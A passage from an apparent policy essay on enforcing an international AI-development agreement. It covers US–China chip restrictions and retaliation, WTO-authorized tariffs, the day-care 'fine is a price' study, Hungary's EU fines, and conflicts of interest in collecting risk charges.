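China can retaliate against penalties. On November 17, 2026, its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that a week later China extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until January 27, 2027. China could still retaliate by letting the ban resume, since manufacturers need these materials for electronics and weapons.

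Such threats have worked before. In October 2025 the United States suspended a rule that had extended its blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, while China paused new limits on rare earth exports, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025). The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of disrupted trade has since reshaped American chip policy. The November rule shows that the United States will still risk retaliation to protect its lead in AI, but it has not yet done so to make AI safer.

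Retaliation is less of an obstacle if both countries have accepted the same penalty beforehand, because each could then use its power to hurt the other to enforce the agreement. The long dispute over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing shows that powerful economies can keep penalties against each other within authorized limits. The World Trade Organization let the United States impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year in 2019, and let the European Union do the same to about $4 billion of American goods in 2020. Both stayed within those amounts and suspended the tariffs in 2021. But the United States received its authorization 15 years after the case began, and the dispute was between allies and concerned only aircraft.

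### Paying to take the risk

A state can pay a risk charge and continue lean development, and the charge might even make it more willing to do so. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centers in Israel, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled at those six centers and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting apparently decided that they were now paying for the service. Similarly, a government that hesitates to endanger other countries could stop hesitating once it is charged for doing so.

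That fine was about $3, probably much less than the trouble it was meant to prevent. But even a large fine may not stop a government that cares enough about the outcome. In June 2024 the EU's top court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each day that it kept asylum rules the court had found unlawful. Hungary refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from its EU funds, but Hungary still kept the rules for more than a year. An agreement that forbids a practice outright would therefore need penalties that keep rising until the breach ends.

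It also matters who gets the money. The United States turned a security restriction into a source of income when it let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China for a share of the revenue. The payment did not make the chips less dangerous, and the Treasury earned more when more chips were sold. A fund that received risk charges would have the same conflict of interest, since it would collect 10 from each lean round and 1 from each careful one. The assessors' budget should therefore not depend on what they charge.
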